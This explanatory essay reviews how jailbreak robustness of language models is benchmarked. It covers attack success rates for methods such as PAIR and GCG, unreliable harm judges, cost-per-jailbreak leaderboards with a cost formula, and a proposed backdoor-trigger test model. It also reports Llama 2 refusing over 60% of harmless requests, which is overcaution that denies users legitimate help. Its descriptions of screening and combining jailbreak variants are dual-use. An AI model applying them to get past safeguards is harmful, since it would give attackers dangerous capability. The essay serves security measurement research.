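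| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which a second language model writes the prompts | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular handwritten prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A handwritten template improved by random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama 2 would have seemed nearly immune to someone who had run only the first three attacks. It also seemed safe partly because it refused so many requests, including more than 60% of the harmless ones. Vicuna, another open model, refused 9% of the harmless requests.

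JailbreakBench tested defenses much less thoroughly. Chao and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked on the undefended model, so no attack took the defense into account. A defense called Erase-and-Check cut the success rate of the fourth attack on Llama 2 from 90% to 25%. The researchers acknowledged that an adaptive attack might do better. Given the history of image defenses, the drop to 25% is weak evidence that the defense works.

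### What counts as a harmful answer

Checking an image classifier's error means comparing two labels, while checking a jailbreak requires reading the answer and deciding whether it is harmful. Chao's group compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78.3%, and the best judge, a Llama 3 model, 90.7%. The experts agreed with one another only about 95% of the time. With error rates like these, a ranking could not separate models that differ by a quarter of a percentage point, as adjacent models on RobustBench often do.

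The rules for judging differ as well. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to help, even if the code it wrote doesn't work, because they want to measure willingness separately from ability. They also found that changing the maximum answer length could shift success rates by up to 30%. Schwinn and colleagues add that some benchmarks count it as a failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, although some developers never trained their models to avoid this.

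A single success rate also gives every jailbreak the same weight, however serious it is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### No natural limit on the attacker

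The norm budget exists because a large enough change to an image can change its correct label. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, for example, is not an attack. A language model that gives instructions for a weapon has failed whatever the prompt was, so Rando and colleagues see no comparable reason to limit the prompt. But having no limit creates odd cases, such as a model that produces harmful text by repeating a passage the user has just typed, which gives the user nothing new.

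Researchers can still limit which attacks they consider. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) does this using perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is, which is high for the gibberish that automatic attacks tend to produce. But people also jailbreak models with fluent, ordinary-looking prompts, so a model could do well under this limit and still be easy to jailbreak.

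### Weak automatic attacks and changing models

PGD can follow the gradient by changing pixel values in tiny steps, but an attack on text has to swap whole tokens, and gradients are a poor guide to which swap will help. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters, so producing one for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviors would take five and a half days on one graphics processor. Schwinn's and Rando's groups both cite evidence that human experts still find worse failures than automatic attacks do. AI agents can already build attacks on some image defenses and may narrow that gap.

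Evaluators of language models also lose a useful check on an attack's strength. For images, they can remove the norm budget and confirm that the attack then succeeds every time. Attacks on language models have no budget to remove, and Schwinn's group points out that they still often fail without considerable human effort. When an attack fails, an evaluator therefore can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

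The most widely used models are also closed, and their developers can change them without notice. The popular handwritten prompt in the table failed on every behavior with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chao's group thinks OpenAI had probably patched the models against it. Nobody outside the company could check whether the models had become more robust or a filter was just catching that one prompt.

### Two diagnoses

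Schwinn's group says image defenses improved slowly because researchers chased better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously, and thinks that work on language models could repeat the mistake. It proposes studying narrower problems with measurable answers. A benchmark could test only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which software can detect much more reliably than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Success is then unambiguous, and researchers know that a working prompt exists, so they can tell that an attack is too weak if it fails to find one.

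The group also asks for community leaderboards and for research access to closed models whose versions stay fixed for a guaranteed period. Although the group blames metric-chasing, the record on images partly supports its request for leaderboards. Researchers chased numbers before 2020 as well, and the largest overclaims among listed defenses disappeared once authors and outsiders ran the same strong attack. Language models lack a comparable attack.

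Rando's group is more pessimistic. The version of its paper revised for the 2026 ICML conference has the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and warns that another decade of work may achieve little because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper also discusses four opposing views:

- **Researchers are finally studying the real problem.** Small pixel changes were always a simplification. The field could invent similar toy problems for text, but has mostly chosen to face realistic attackers.
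- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent.** An image classifier has to say "cat" for some images and not for others, while a model should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando's group replies that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
- **Layers of safeguards may be enough.** The group accepts that they protect users, but objects that complicated, secret systems prevent rigorous testing.
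- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** The group grants that this may be true of typical attacks, but says worst-case security has barely improved.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rando's group also recommends well-defined smaller problems for scientific work, but defends demonstrations on vaguer ones when the danger is clear. Schwinn's group concedes that success on a simplified problem could create false confidence, since deployed systems combine a model with filters and monitoring. Newer rankings can test only the last of the four opposing views.

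### Ranking models by what it costs to break them

HarmBench and JailbreakBench tested models that are now years out of date, and several newer projects have replaced them. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a trial version of a jailbreak benchmark released by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark covers only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons says its judges still make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons also publishes the results without naming the models. The AI security company Gray Swan does name the models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had tested 54 models against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons by late 2026.

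In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, took a different approach by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They then drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

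The harmful requests fall into five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each variant went through up to three stages, separately for each model and area:

1. Try it on 8 requests, and continue if at least half succeed.
2. Try it on 24 others, with the same condition.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the area. If at least 75% succeed, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

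An answer counted as a jailbreak only if automated judges found that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful details. On 600 answers that people had also labeled, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
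|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These differences are far too large for judging errors to explain, and they give some support to the view that safeguards have improved. A professional tester in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* also says that some safeguards have become much better. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses.

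But the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm's group says such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the ranking is least certain at the top. The tests don't measure the worst-case security that Rando's group cares about. Even within the test, finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random variants is compatible with about 0.3% of all variants working, which would be more than 300,000.

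### How the dollar figure works

The averages in the table divide the money spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, however, and ten slight variations on the same idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm's group therefore also modeled an attacker who screens variants cheaply and confirms only the promising ones:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\;\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\;r$$

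- c̄ is the average price of one attempt.
- K₁ is the number of attempts in the quick screen (8), K the number needed to confirm a jailbreak (103), and s̄ the average chance of passing the screen.
- |V| is the number of variants, and w_v the chance that variant v passes both tests.
- r is 1 if the successful variants are all different, and larger if they resemble one another.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one variant in ten passes the screen. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant. If the chances w_v add up to 20 for 1,000 variants, the attacker must try about 50 of them. With r at 1.5, the expected cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26.

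The measured cost of an attack depends heavily on how it is defined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. The modeled attacker pays $206, and one who skips the screen pays $954. For cyberattacks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, skipping the screen raises the cost from $581 to about $6,200, which moves the model's safeguards from "moderate" to "strong" on FAR.AI's scale. The ranking is more trustworthy than the prices, because the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm's group tried.

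### Cost compared with accuracy

The main advantage of a cost score is that it doesn't require a limit on the attacker. With no limit on methods or time, attackers may eventually break every model, and every model's accuracy score would then be zero. A cost score can still separate a model that breaks for $58 from one that takes thousands of dollars. It also reflects the effect of persistence. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt at a chemical-weapons jailbreak had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 76% for the first model and more than 99% for the second. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt does not mean that a determined attacker will fail.

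Cost and accuracy scores can both overstate a model's robustness, because a better attack can only lower them. AutoAttack's score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the cost of one search method is an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest. The $14,000 figure for the two unbroken models is a lower bound only for attackers who use FAR.AI's search method.

Measuring security in dollars also creates a problem that accuracy doesn't have. The formula multiplies everything by the price of an attempt, so a developer who doubled the price of using a model would double its measured security without improving any safeguard. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) avoids this by counting the attacker's arithmetic operations instead. It found that the computation needed to break a model varied up to fivefold between types of harm, and that larger models gained much more protection against gradient attacks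 than against templates that need little computation. But this method would count a ready-made jailbreak copied from a list as requiring no computation. The usual way to estimate operations also requires knowing the model's size, which companies often keep secret.

FAR.AI's cost score also has no counterpart to clean accuracy, so a model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak and would share first place. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreaks, and for answering harmless ones. This makes refusing everything a bad strategy, but the index has to weigh wrong refusals relative to dangerous answers. That weighting is a value judgment, and a single index applies the same one to every user.

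The most interesting entry on RobustBench is the one that sets a new record, whereas in a ranking of language models it is the capable model that is easiest to break, because someone looking for help with a weapon can switch to it. A better safeguard on the top model would do little to stop that person as long as Grok 4.5 could be broken for $58.
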